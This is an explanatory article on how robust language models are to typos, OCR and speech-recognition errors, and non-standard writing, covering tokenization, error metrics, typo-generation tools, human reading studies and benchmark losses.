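# Robustness of language models to typos, noisy input and non-standard writing

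## Kinds of noisy input and how a language model reads text

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots, coding assistants, and many translation and search tools run on LLMs. Much of their input comes from people who type in a hurry, dictate to a phone, photograph a page or write in a language they are still learning. Researchers call a model robust if it performs as well on such text as on clean text when the difference should not change the answer.

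The rows below show one question that a visitor to a city might ask a chatbot. The first row shows the question as a careful writer would type it, and the others show how it might look if it reached the chatbot in other ways.

| Route | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Clean | Which café near the museum is open tomorrow morning? |
| Mistyped | Which café naer the musuem is open tomorow morning? |
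| Scanned | Which café near the rnuseum is open tornorrow moming? |
| Dictated | um which café near the museum is uh is open tomorrow mourning |
| Texting style | which café nr the museum is open 2moro morning |
| Without accents | Which cafe near the museum is open tomorrow morning? |
| Learner's English | Which café near of museum is opened tomorrow at morning? |

Most readers would answer all seven the same way. Noise here means any departure of the input from standard written form that leaves the writer's intended meaning at least partly recoverable. Some noise leaves the meaning uncertain. "Is opened" could conceivably be a question about who unlocks the door, and a reader who saw only the word "mourning" would have no reason to think of breakfast.

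A typo is a slip of the fingers. "Naer" is almost certainly a typo, since nobody thinks the word is spelled that way. "Tomorow" could also be a typo, or the writer may think it is correct, and the string alone doesn't show which. Linguists distinguish the two cases. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that they use "error" when the writer doesn't know the correct form and "mistake" when the cause is something like tiredness or carelessness. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that second-language writers make more spelling errors than native writers, but that the errors fall into similar categories. Learners also write sentences like the last one in the table, where every word is in the dictionary but the grammar is wrong.

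Scanned text comes from optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of text into characters. Unlike a typist, OCR confuses letters that look alike, so it can turn "m" into "rn" or "rn" into "m". Automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, confuses words that sound alike. Its errors tend to be correctly spelled words that the speaker didn't say, and it may also keep the speaker's hesitations and omit punctuation.

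Some dictation tools now pass the transcript through a language model that tidies it before sending it on. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, treat this tidying as a separate source of noise. They wrote about twenty versions, typed and spoken, of a school maths question about how many sheets of paper Miguel uses in a month. The chatty version begins "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads". In one of the tidied versions, the tool has removed the fillers, but it has also moved the question to the front and condensed the facts into a single clause after it, producing a sentence that the speaker never said and may never see.

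### Deliberate spellings and attacks

Unlike the errors in the mistyped row, the spellings in the texting row are deliberate. People write "2moro" to save effort, stretch "wow" to a dozen letters for emphasis, or spell a word as their region or their friends pronounce it. Sperduti and Moreo explain that sociolinguists prefer the term "spelling variation" here, because "misspelling" implies that the writer made a mistake. Correcting such a text can remove information, since "goooood" is stronger praise for a film than "good". Dropped accents fall between deliberate variation and error, because some people omit them by choice and others have a keyboard that makes them awkward to type. Losing an accent rarely matters in English, but in Spanish it can turn *papá* (father) into *papa* (potato).

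An attack, or adversarial input, is a change that someone picks because it makes a system fail. A spammer who writes "cl0sed" with a zero wants the filter to miss the word and the human reader to understand it. The string may look just like an ordinary typo, but an attacker can try many changes and keep the one that does the most harm, whereas a tired typist hits a more or less arbitrary letter. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, describe adversarial changes as worst cases that seldom come up in everyday use, and add that most methods for finding them need access to the model's internals. A failure rate under attack is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary users will experience.

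The ordinary noise that researchers study is either natural, meaning errors that people or devices made and someone collected, or synthetic, meaning errors that a program inserted by rule. Most published measurements use synthetic noise because it is easy to produce and the clean original is always available for comparison.

The available counts of how much noise real systems receive are rough. *PromptSet* (2024) collected prompts (instructions to a language model) that programmers wrote. A spell-checker flagged close to 28,000 apparent errors in the English prompts, many of them proper names or code terms. After filtering, 16,989 remained, and hand-checking a sample of 200 suggested that only 33% to 40% of those were genuine. That still works out to a typo in about one prompt in eight, even though people wrote these prompts for software to run repeatedly. Search-style input strays further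 from standard prose. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), only 21.0% of 1,000 real user queries from a working Danish system were well-formed sentences, and 40.4% were strings of keywords. Keyword queries can be spelled correctly, so these figures measure distance from standard sentences rather than the rate of typos.

### From characters to vectors

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, called a code point, and covers more than 150,000 characters so far. The UTF-8 encoding then writes each code point as one to four bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the scheme in full. Unaccented English letters take one byte each and "é" takes two, so "cafe" is four bytes long and "café" is five. The letters "e" and "é" look similar to a reader but have no bytes in common.

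Most language models read text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A few models read bytes directly. A vocabulary of whole words would always be incomplete, because new words keep appearing however much text one collects, while single characters are very small units to build meaning from. Subword tokenization is a compromise that splits text into character sequences that occur often, so a common word stays whole and a rare one is split into several pieces.

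The most familiar method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. Jurafsky and Martin demonstrate it on the six-word corpus "set new new renew reset renew". The most frequent pair is "n" followed by "e", which occurs four times, so "ne" becomes a new token. The next merge joins "ne" and "w" into "new". After a few more rounds, the vocabulary also contains "re" at the start of a word, and then "renew" as a single token. To read new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

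Swapping two adjacent letters turns "renew" into the typo "reenw". The first merge joins an "n" to an "e" directly after it, but in the typo the "n" is followed by a "w". The token "ne" therefore never forms, and neither do "new" and "renew", which are built from it. The tokenizer produces four tokens, "re", "e", "n" and "w", instead of the single token "renew".

Real vocabularies contain between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, but they work the same way. In an example from the lecture notes for *COMS 4705*, a Columbia University course on language processing, "undoubtedly" stays whole despite its length because the vocabulary contains it, while "beeaaaach" is split into pieces. Correctly spelled words can be split too. Jurafsky and Martin found that the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, keeps "anyhow" as one token in the middle of a sentence but splits it into "Any" and "how" when it is capitalized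 at the start of one.

The last step turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that the model can calculate with. The model looks up the vector using the token's identification number, which doesn't describe the token itself. Krishna (2026), in a University of Washington lecture, illustrates the problem with an older scheme that gave each word a list of zeros with a single one in it. "Hotel" and "motel" had their ones in different places, and nothing in the two lists recorded that the words are alike in spelling or meaning. Vectors learned during training do capture similar meanings, because words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar numbers. But each token has its own vector, so the vector for "renew" reflects the training sentences that contained that token, while the vectors for "re", "e", "n" and "w" reflect other sentences. A person who reads "reenw" can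 see the letters of "renew" in nearly the right order, whereas the model has to recover the word from the pieces and the rest of the sentence.

### Edits, edit distance and error rates

Four basic edits describe most typing errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a nonsense sentence about colorless green ideas. An insertion adds a character ("greenm"), typically when a finger hits a second key. A deletion drops one ("Coorless"). A substitution replaces one character with another ("ideaa"), most often a neighbour on the keyboard. A transposition swaps two adjacent characters ("furioulsy"), which tends to happen when one hand types ahead of the other.

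Edit distance is the smallest number of such edits needed to turn one string into another. Some versions, including the one in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, leave out transposition, so "teh" is two edits from "the". Hu and colleagues count a swap as one edit, which makes the distance one. Edit distance doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. "I can not come" and "I can now come" are one edit apart but have opposite meanings, while the chatty version of the question about Miguel is dozens of edits from the original and has the same meaning.

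For scans and transcripts, researchers usually divide the distance by the length of the correct text. If S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct the output, and N is the length of the correct text, then

error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Errors can be counted in words, which gives the word error rate, or in characters, which gives the character error rate. Suppose a speaker says "the cat sat on the mat" and the software writes "the cat sad on mat". Of the six words in the correct sentence, one is wrong ("sad" for "sat") and one is missing (the second "the"), so the word error rate is 2/6, or about 33%. In characters, "d" replaces "t", and the three letters of "the" and a space are missing. That makes five errors against a correct text of 22 characters, including spaces, so the character error rate is 5/22, or about 23%.

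The two rates can differ by much more than this. A scan with one wrong letter in every five-letter word has a character error rate of about 17%, counting spaces, and a word error rate of 100%. Either rate can exceed 100%, because a faulty system can insert any number of extra words. Both rates also weight all errors equally, so dropping "not" from a transcript of a doctor's instructions raises the word error rate no more than dropping "um".

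### Measuring what noise costs

Error rates describe the text, and the effect on the model is measured as a drop in its score on some task. Researchers report this drop in either absolute or relative terms, which are easy to confuse. Zhao and colleagues tested Gemma, a family of models from Google, on several tasks in Arabic. The average score was 51.3 on clean text and 46.3 at a typo rate of 10%, meaning one inserted typo for every ten words. The absolute drop is the difference between the two scores, 5.0 percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the clean score, 5.0/51.3, or 9.7%. In Bengali, the same models fell from 47.3 to 42.3, which is again 5.0 points but a relative drop of 10.6%, because the clean score was lower.

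A "drop of 5%" means little unless the reader knows whether it is absolute or relative. Hu and colleagues report both for some of their results. Scattering "um" and "you know" through clean written questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average, a relative drop of 4.4%. Relative drops look alarming when the clean score is low (a fall from 10% to 5% is a relative drop of 50%), and they can look too mild on multiple-choice tests. A model that falls from 30% to 25% on four-option questions has a relative drop of only 17%, but it is now doing no better than guessing. Small differences of either kind also call for some caution. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, though flips in opposite directions largely cancel in an average.

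Most benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models, consist of clean text, so their scores don't measure how well models handle noisy input. The best model on clean text is not always the best on noisy text. When Moradi and Samwald tested four older models on sorting questions by type, ELMo scored lowest on the clean set, with 84.8, but highest after a stray letter was added, with 80.4, while RoBERTa fell from 93.1 to 79.2. Five years later, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reported a similar result from a comparison of 41 models at working out what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, at 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That result comes from a single random draw of errors over 500 requests.

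## Making realistic test noise, and how people read it

Most robustness tests use synthetic noise, so their results depend partly on the program that inserts the errors. The program may make errors no typist would make, or damage a question so badly that nobody could answer it.

### How MulTypo makes a typo

Zhao and colleagues wrote a program called MulTypo for their multilingual tests. It imitates typing on a physical keyboard, using the layout for each of its twelve languages. The user chooses a typo rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words and rounds the result to get the number of typos. "Which café near the museum is open tomorrow morning?" has nine words, so a rate of 10% produces one typo and a rate of 70% produces six.

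For each typo, the program draws a word at random, with

P(word) = √(length of the word) / (sum of √(length) over all the words).

"Tomorrow" has eight letters and "is" has two, so their weights are about 2.83 and 1.41. The nine weights add up to 19.3, so "tomorrow" has a 15% chance of getting a typo and "is" has a 7% chance. Longer words get more typos in real typing too, but under this rule a word four times as long is only twice as likely to get one. A word's weight halves after it gets a typo, which spreads the errors out but still allows two in the same word.

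The position within the word is also random, with later letters more likely to be picked. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights in between rise in equal steps. In "museum", the first "m" never changes, the "u" after it has a 13% chance of being picked and the final "m" has a 27% chance. Zhao and colleagues chose these weights because typists rarely get the start of a word wrong.

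MulTypo gives deletion, replacement and transposition a probability of 28.25% each. Insertion has a probability of 15.25%, because it is less common in records of people's keystrokes. A replacement has to be the key immediately to the left or right, so "e" can become "w" or "r" but not "d". A transposition has to involve both hands, so on an English keyboard "the" can become "teh". People can also type "naer" for "near", but MulTypo can't produce that typo because the left hand types both "e" and "a".

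MulTypo does not change numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as "three" and "hundred". If a typo turned "30 sheets" into "39 sheets", the question would still make sense but have a different answer, and a model that answered it correctly would be marked wrong. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic, since people do mistype numbers. The program also rejects edits that cancel each other out. Without that check, it could turn "word" into "eord" and back, and count two typos in a word that is spelled correctly.

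It does not cover phones, autocorrect, or languages such as Chinese, where people usually type the sound of a word and pick the characters from a list.

### How realistic the typos are

Zhao and colleagues tested MulTypo against a simpler program that makes the same four kinds of edit at random, without accounting for keyboard layout. At least 15 people per language each saw 30 sentences, 15 from each program, and marked the typos in each as natural or unnatural. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's sentences natural, against 4.79 of those with random edits. MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages. The exception was Arabic, where it scored 6.00 and the random edits 6.60.

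The instructions may have helped MulTypo. They described natural typos as ones people might realistically make on a physical keyboard, such as errors influenced by "the keyboard layout or adjacent keys", an example that nearly describes how MulTypo works. The raters also saw no sentences that people had actually mistyped, so we can't tell whether 10 out of 15 is close to what real typos would score.

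A second comparison did include real errors. WikiTypos is a collection of corrections from Wikipedia's edit history, each pairing a wrong form with the right one. Zhao and colleagues put the wrong forms into benchmark questions in four languages and gave the questions to a small model, gemma-3-4b-it. The table shows its scores at the lowest and highest typo rates.

| Typo rate and source | Inference (XNLI) | Reading (Belebele) | Knowledge (MMMLU) | Arithmetic (MGSM) | Translation (Flores200) |
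|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random edits | 56.25 | 74.83 | 35.73 | 46.90 | 35.47 |
| 10%, WikiTypos | 57.65 | 73.07 | 37.80 | 53.30 | 35.20 |
| 10%, MulTypo | 55.83 | 76.58 | 43.43 | 53.80 | 35.35 |
| 70%, random edits | 40.67 | 56.20 | 30.62 | 12.00 | 24.21 |
| 70%, WikiTypos | 38.80 | 52.65 | 30.45 | 16.40 | 22.47 |
| 70%, MulTypo | 43.20 | 61.85 | 31.27 | 38.80 | 29.68 |

In Zhao and colleagues' tests across five tasks and three typo rates, including 40%, the model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of 15 cases. MulTypo came in the middle in only two cases, which contradicts their statement that it generally falls between the other two.

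They also take the results as support for MulTypo's realism, because models have probably seen realistic errors in training and so handle them better. If that were the main influence, the real errors in WikiTypos should do the least damage, but with errors in 70% of words, they did more damage than random edits on four of the five tasks. WikiTypos is an imperfect standard, because some of its corrections replace one word with another of a different meaning, and no ordinary text has errors in 70% of its words. Still, the scores mainly show that MulTypo's errors are mild. It leaves first letters and numbers unchanged, and keeping the numbers intact is bound to help on arithmetic. Changing only unimportant letters could raise scores further without making the errors more realistic.

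Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of adjacent keys by changing the same number of letters in two ways. Replacing letters with neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by 3.07 points on average, and replacing them with random letters lowered it by 3.61. The difference is statistically significant but small, so adjacent keys alone can't explain MulTypo's large lead on arithmetic.

A program that simulates keyboard slips also misses many of the errors people make. Hahn and Bisk (2019), in *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, took misspellings from a collection of writing by learners of English. Of these errors, 36.2% came from spelling a word as it sounds and only 10.5% from hitting the wrong key. The proportions would be different for fluent typists, but a program that simulates only mistyped keys would still produce "definately" only by chance.

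Such misspellings may matter more than slips. Moradi and Samwald compared random letter edits with entries from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. BERT, a 2018 model from Google, scored 90.4 when sorting clean questions by type. It scored between 76.1 and 78.8 when a letter was wrong, missing, extra or out of place, and 58.4 with common misspellings. The common misspellings did the most damage for all four models on all five tasks. This is evidence against the idea that familiar errors are easy for models, though the four tested are much older and smaller than current ones.

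Researchers therefore have to choose between collected errors and generated ones. Collected errors are ones that people really made, but researchers still have to decide how many to insert and where. A generator makes those choices explicit and repeatable, but it only produces the errors its rules allow.

### Checking that the question survives

When a typo makes a question unanswerable, a wrong answer isn't evidence of how robust the model is. Researchers can check for task preservation by asking people whether they can still tell what the original task was.

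Liu, Yang and colleagues at Harvard (2026) ran this check on MulTypo's output for *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. They took 45 prompts from six benchmarks and made a version of each at three typo rates, for a total of 135 versions. Two members of the team compared each version with the original, and a third settled any disagreements. A version passed only if it kept the original's overall meaning and the information needed to do the task.

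| Typo rate | Prompts that kept the task |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.7% |
| 0.7 | 63.3% |

At the highest rate, more than a third of the prompts had lost something essential, so a drop in score there reflects both the model's failures and flaws in the test. Even at a rate of 0.1, about one in nine prompts failed the check.

These percentages are approximate. Liu and colleagues also rated prompts that had both typos and imitations of learners' grammatical errors, and 91.7%, 79.2% and 70.8% of those passed at the same three rates. Adding grammatical errors can't make a prompt clearer, but this second check used a different and smaller set of original prompts, which alone was enough to move the figures by several points. The raters could also see the clean prompt, which makes garbled words easier to recognize.

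Moradi and Samwald had run a similar study with 20 participants, who also saw the originals. The participants judged that 94% of the texts with one to three small changes, mostly to single letters, were understandable and kept their meaning. When the program instead deleted words, reordered them, swapped in synonyms or added or removed negation, only 39% of the texts were still meaningful and had the same correct answer. Another 12% made sense but needed a different answer, and 49% no longer made sense.

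One remedy is to recalculate the score using only the questions that kept their meaning. Hu and colleagues did this, using a language model to judge which questions qualified. For random letter replacements, the relative drop in score hardly changed, from 5.9% to 5.3%. For a dictation tool that compressed the question into fewer words, the drop shrank from 24.1% to 14.9%, so a large part of the apparent loss came from questions that the tool had turned into different ones.

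### Checking that the change is more than chance

Models can also change their answers when nothing in the input has changed. Hu and colleagues found this while testing a set of typing and speech errors that they call HIVE. They used a paired design, in which a model answers each question once clean and once with errors, and the researchers compare the two answers to the same question. If each answer scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the effect of the noise over N questions is

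change in accuracy = (1/N) × sum of (noisy score − clean score).

Pairing each noisy question with its clean version keeps an unusually hard set of questions from being mistaken for an effect of typos. It also separates the questions that the noise "broke" (right when clean, wrong when noisy) from those it "fixed" (the reverse). Some fixes occur whenever a model is unsure of its answers.

In the repeat run on clean questions, 7.5% of the answers flipped, even though Hu and colleagues had set the models to pick the most probable token at every step, which should give the same answer each time. The answers flipped because the computer handles questions in batches and doesn't always add numbers in the same order, which produces tiny rounding differences. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it can change too.

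With 200 questions, 7.5% is 15 changed answers. If about half go from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, a researcher who counts only the newly wrong answers will find seven or eight, nearly 4% of the test, even with no typos added. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the typical net change is about √15, or four questions, which is 2 percentage points. A loss of 1 or 2 points in one run of 200 questions is therefore weak evidence that typos lowered accuracy. Hu and colleagues averaged over five models and five random draws for this reason.

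Some published results look like this kind of variation. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the Gemma models' average score in English rose from 56.4 to 57.5 when a tenth of the words had typos, though the typos are unlikely to have helped.

### How people read jumbled letters

People are the usual standard for robustness, since it is unreasonable to fault a model for failing on a typo that people can't read either. The most familiar claim about how people read misspelled words comes from a message that spread online in September 2003. It began "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" and said that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place.

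Nobody at Cambridge had done the research the message describes. A journalist looking for the source contacted the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a Cambridge institute with a large language research group, and a researcher there wrote a page explaining what the message gets wrong. The message may have been based on Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis on scrambled words, written at the University of Nottingham.

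The message is easier to read than its rule suggests. Of the 35 words in its first sentence, 16 have three letters or fewer, so the rule leaves them correctly spelled. Many of the others, such as "wrod", "waht" and "olny", have just two neighbouring letters swapped. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's example, "Arcdocnig to rrceaesh at the Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint", follows the same rule, but most people find "Citonogin" (cognition) much harder to read. Stollznow (2026) agrees in *Sramcbled wrods* that the claim contains some truth but finds no "magical rule" behind it.

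Readers tolerate small changes in letter order. In a typical experiment, a string of letters flashes on a screen just before a real word. "Jugde" helps people recognize "judge", but "jupfe", which replaces the same two letters with wrong ones, does not. Psychologists call this the transposed-letter effect. It is strongest when the swapped letters are next to each other. Baboons that have learned to tell words from nonwords also show it.

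People read text with jumbled letters more slowly, however. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, recorded people's eye movements as they read sentences with transposed letters. According to antmarakis, in *Jumbled letters*, a blog summary of the experiment, participants read normal text at 255 words a minute. The rate fell by 11% to 227 when the swaps were in the middle of words, by 26% to 189 when they were at the end, and by 36% to 163 when they were at the start. Participants still did fairly well on questions about what they had read, and the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit notes that people often don't notice such misspellings.

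MulTypo never changes the first letter of a word, which by this measure matters most to people. But it gives the most weight to the last letter, where errors slow readers more than errors in the middle do.

### Reading whole texts full of errors

Most experiments on misspelling show people single sentences with one error each. Hahn and Bisk instead tracked the eyes of 16 native English speakers as they read 20 newspaper articles, averaging 323 words, with errors throughout. Each article had four versions, which combined two error rates (10% or 50% of the words) with two error types, transpositions ("innocetn") and misspellings that people had actually made ("inocent"). Each participant read one version of every article, then chose the missing name in a sentence about it from four options.

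They chose correctly 72% of the time. In an earlier study, people who read the same articles without errors scored 70%. Hahn and Bisk conclude that errors didn't impair comprehension. This fits the data but goes slightly beyond them, partly because the two groups were different people. The 72% also combines both error rates, so it could hide some loss in the articles where half the words were wrong. With 320 answers in total, a true drop of a few points would be hard to detect.

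Eye tracking showed that when people first looked at a misspelled word, they spent 265 milliseconds on it, against 243 for a correct one. They were also less likely to skip it. They looked more often at transpositions than at real misspellings, probably because readers have seen "inocent" before, while "innocetn" ends in a pair of letters that almost never ends an English word. When half the words were wrong, people slowed down by about 7 milliseconds a word, even on the correct ones.

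Hahn and Bisk used surprisal, a measure of how unexpected something is, to explain the last result. The surprisal of a word is −log P(word | the text so far), so a predictable word scores close to zero. Errors make it harder to predict each word from the text before it, so every word becomes a little more surprising.

They calculated surprisal with two small language models. One processed whole words, using a fixed list of 10,000 and treating every other word as the same "unknown" item. It gave misspelled words lower surprisal than correct ones, because unknown words are common even in clean news. The other model processed one character at a time, and the surprisal of a word was the sum over its characters. This surprisal matched the human pattern of reading difficulty. It was higher for misspelled words than for correct ones, higher for transpositions than for real misspellings, and higher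 for all words at the 50% error rate. It also predicted reading times better when calculated on the text with errors than on a corrected copy.

### Working out what the writer meant

Psychologists often describe this kind of reading as inference over a noisy channel. The writer has a meaning in mind, something may go wrong on the way to the page, and the reader works backwards from the text. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, credit the rule to work on sentence comprehension by Levy in 2008 and by Gibson and colleagues in 2013. It says that

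P(meaning | text) ∝ P(text | meaning) × P(meaning).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely the writer would be to produce this text if they had a particular meaning in mind. The second, called the prior, is how likely they were to have that meaning in mind, before considering the text.

Suppose a friend writes "meet me at the bat at six". They might mean "bar", since "r" and "t" are next to each other on the keyboard, or they might mean "bat".

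| Intended word | P(text given meaning) | P(meaning) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| bar | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.00006 |
| bat | 0.98 | 0.00001 | 0.0000098 |

The typo is improbable, but meeting at a bat is far less probable. "Bar" is therefore about six times as likely as "bat", or 86% if these are the only two options. If the friend is a zookeeper with a bat enclosure, the prior for "bat" might rise to 0.001. Its prior times its likelihood is then 0.00098, which makes "bat" the more likely reading, at 94%.

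The same calculation shows why numbers are a special case. A reader who sees "39 sheets on a pad" has no reason to suspect that the writer meant 30, because the two numbers have similar priors and "39" matches the text exactly.

People seem to weigh both terms. Wu and Cai describe experiments with the sentence "the mother gave the candle the daughter", which literally means that the mother gave the daughter to the candle. Listeners often decide that the speaker left out "to". They do so more often when the speaker has a strong foreign accent, presumably because they expect more slips. The accent made no difference when the plausible reading was two edits away instead of one.

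Readers also learn which errors to expect from a particular source. In another experiment that Wu and Cai describe, people corrected what they believed were transcripts of someone's speech. One group saw many sentences with two words swapped, and the other saw a mixture of errors. The first group more often corrected "the oven cleaned the grandmother" by swapping the nouns back. Realistic test noise matters for the same reason. A reader who knows what mistakes people usually make can use that knowledge on real typos, but that knowledge is little help with errors that follow no human pattern.

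### People and models on the same text

None of these studies gave people and a language model the same noisy questions and scored both on their answers. Hahn and Bisk came closest, since their participants and models read identical articles. But they compared reading times with surprisal, and only the people answered questions. Moradi and Samwald asked people whether a text was still understandable, while the models had to classify it or find an answer. Understanding a question is easier than answering it, so the 94% from their participants can't be compared directly with the models' scores.

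Comparing raters' judgements with a model's accuracy can be misleading, as Liu and colleagues' results show. At a typo rate of 0.7, their raters found the task intact in 63.3% of prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 91.0% of the school maths problems in one of the six benchmarks. These figures don't show that the model reads typos better than people do, because the 63.3% is an average over all six benchmarks, and a prompt can lose a detail that the raters consider essential and still contain enough to work out the answer. The model may also have seen the clean problems in training. A fair comparison would need people to answer the noisy questions without seeing the originals.

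## What typing errors cost, by task and amount

Typos usually lower a model's score by an amount that depends on the task, the kind of error and the number of errors. In English, when one word in ten has a typo, the score often drops by only a point or two.

### Losses by task

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 freely downloadable models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on text with typos generated by MulTypo. The five tasks were answering questions about a passage, answering general-knowledge questions, solving school arithmetic problems, translating sentences, and language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70% and kept the instructions free of typos.

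Typos lowered scores least on language inference. Averaged over languages, the Qwen models scored almost the same at a typo rate of 10% as on clean text. Even the OLMo models, which were trained mainly on English, lost fewer than 10 points at 70%. Scores fell most on arithmetic, where the Qwen models dropped from about 40 to about 27 at a rate of 70%, and the Gemma models dropped from about 48 to 33 at only 40%. A few readable words are often enough to show that two sentences contradict each other, whereas misreading "each" or "left" in an arithmetic problem can change the answer.

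The contrast is smaller than it looks, because guessing gives the right answer on language inference about a third of the time. In the earlier comparison with errors from Wikipedia, raising MulTypo's rate from 10% to 70% lowered gemma-3-4b-it's score by a relative 23% on language inference and 28% on arithmetic. The drop on language inference removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

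Zhao and colleagues also used 60 harder problems from AIME, a US maths competition for school students. As with the easier problems, the accuracy of three Qwen models generally fell as the typo rate rose, although with so few problems, each one changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

Prompts often include a few solved examples to show the model what kind of answer to give. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts with zero, one, three and five examples. The examples had typos at the same rate as the test questions, but their correct answers were left intact. For Gemma and Qwen, scores rose with the number of examples up to three, but typos lowered them by about as much as they did without examples. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, also raised scores without reducing the drop caused by typos.

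### Six kinds of slip

Hu and colleagues tested one kind of typing error at a time on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Of the six English benchmarks, three tested arithmetic, one tested programming and two used multiple-choice questions.

To combine the benchmarks, they divided the accuracy with errors by the clean accuracy on each one. If r₁ to r₆ are the six ratios, then

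relative change = (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅ × r₆)^(1/6) − 1.

The table gives this figure for each kind of error, along with the change in percentage points on two of the benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether models pick the true answer over common misconceptions.

| Error | Example | Relative change, all six | GSM8K, points | TruthfulQA, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
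| Letter replaced at random | pazer (paper) | −5.9% | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Neighbouring key instead | paoer (paper) | −5.0% | −4.2 | −4.1 |
| Two letters swapped | sehets (sheets) | −2.8% | −1.9 | −2.8 |
| Neighbouring key as well | pasd (pad) | −2.1% | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| Letter doubled | papper (paper) | −1.4% | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Space missed | aweek (a week) | −0.9% | −1.0 | −1.3 |

The two worst types of error replace a letter, while the other four keep all the original letters. The difference was much larger in a noisier test, where errors changed 15.7% of the characters. Replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, and swapping or doubling them lowered scores by 2.4. Hu and colleagues did not test dropped letters, which account for more than a quarter of MulTypo's typos.

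Four of the six kinds of error lowered scores more on TruthfulQA than on GSM8K, so arithmetic doesn't stand out here as it did with MulTypo. Random replacement lowered the score on the programming benchmark by only 2.5 points, perhaps because Hu and colleagues put errors only in the written description of each task. They left the function name and worked examples unchanged, and a programmer could often guess the task from those alone.

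Some of the loss on GSM8K may also come from familiarity. The problems have been public since 2021, so models may have seen them in training, and typos could make a remembered problem harder to recognize. On GSM1k, a newer set written in the same style, random replacement lowered scores by 2.2 points instead of 5.1, or 43% of the GSM8K loss. The share was 64% for neighbouring-key errors and about 79% for questions reworded as speech. Hu and colleagues conclude that familiarity is not the main source of the harm, but they base this on the reworded questions. These percentages are rough because the losses varied widely between models.

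### How many typos a model can take

Hu and colleagues then varied the share of words with errors from 6% to 100%, with one to three edits in each affected word. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words had an error, then fell steeply. With an error in every word, accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 39.7 points.

Several edits in the same word do more harm than the same number spread across different words. Three edits per word in 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one edit per word in 50%. In a 100-word text, that is 60 edits against 50, so the number of edits explains little of the difference. One wrong key turns "museum" into "musrum", which is easy to read in a sentence about a city visit. Three can turn it into "mysrun", and a reader then has to infer nearly all of the word from the rest of the sentence.

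The flat stretch seems to conflict with the clear losses that Zhao and colleagues report at a typo rate of 10%. Much of the difference comes from the languages tested, since Hu and colleagues tested only English. The next table shows the change in MulTypo scores for English alone, averaged over the tasks.

| Model family | Clean English | 10% typos | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 56.4 | 57.5 | +1.1 |
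| OLMo | 57.5 | 55.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen | 62.3 | 58.8 | −3.5 |

The average loss was 1.4 points. The largest losses were in other languages, such as Bengali, where the Qwen models' scores fell from 38.3 to 31.6.

Qwen's loss of 3.5 points in English is still larger than a flat curve would suggest. Differences between the tests could explain this. More than half of MulTypo's typos delete or replace a letter. Zhao and colleagues also put typos in the answer options and solved examples, while Hu and colleagues changed only the question. Their curve also combines only two models and three benchmarks, so it might not show a loss of a point or two.

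### Arithmetic from GPT-5.2 to an 8B model

Liu and colleagues ran MulTypo on GSM8K with two large models and two small ones, and found a small loss at a 10% typo rate. The last row repeats their raters' figures for prompts that kept the original task.

| GSM8K accuracy, % | Clean | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.4 | Rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 88.9 |
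| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 58.1 |
| Prompts that kept the task (six benchmarks) | – | 88.3 | 76.7 | 63.3 |

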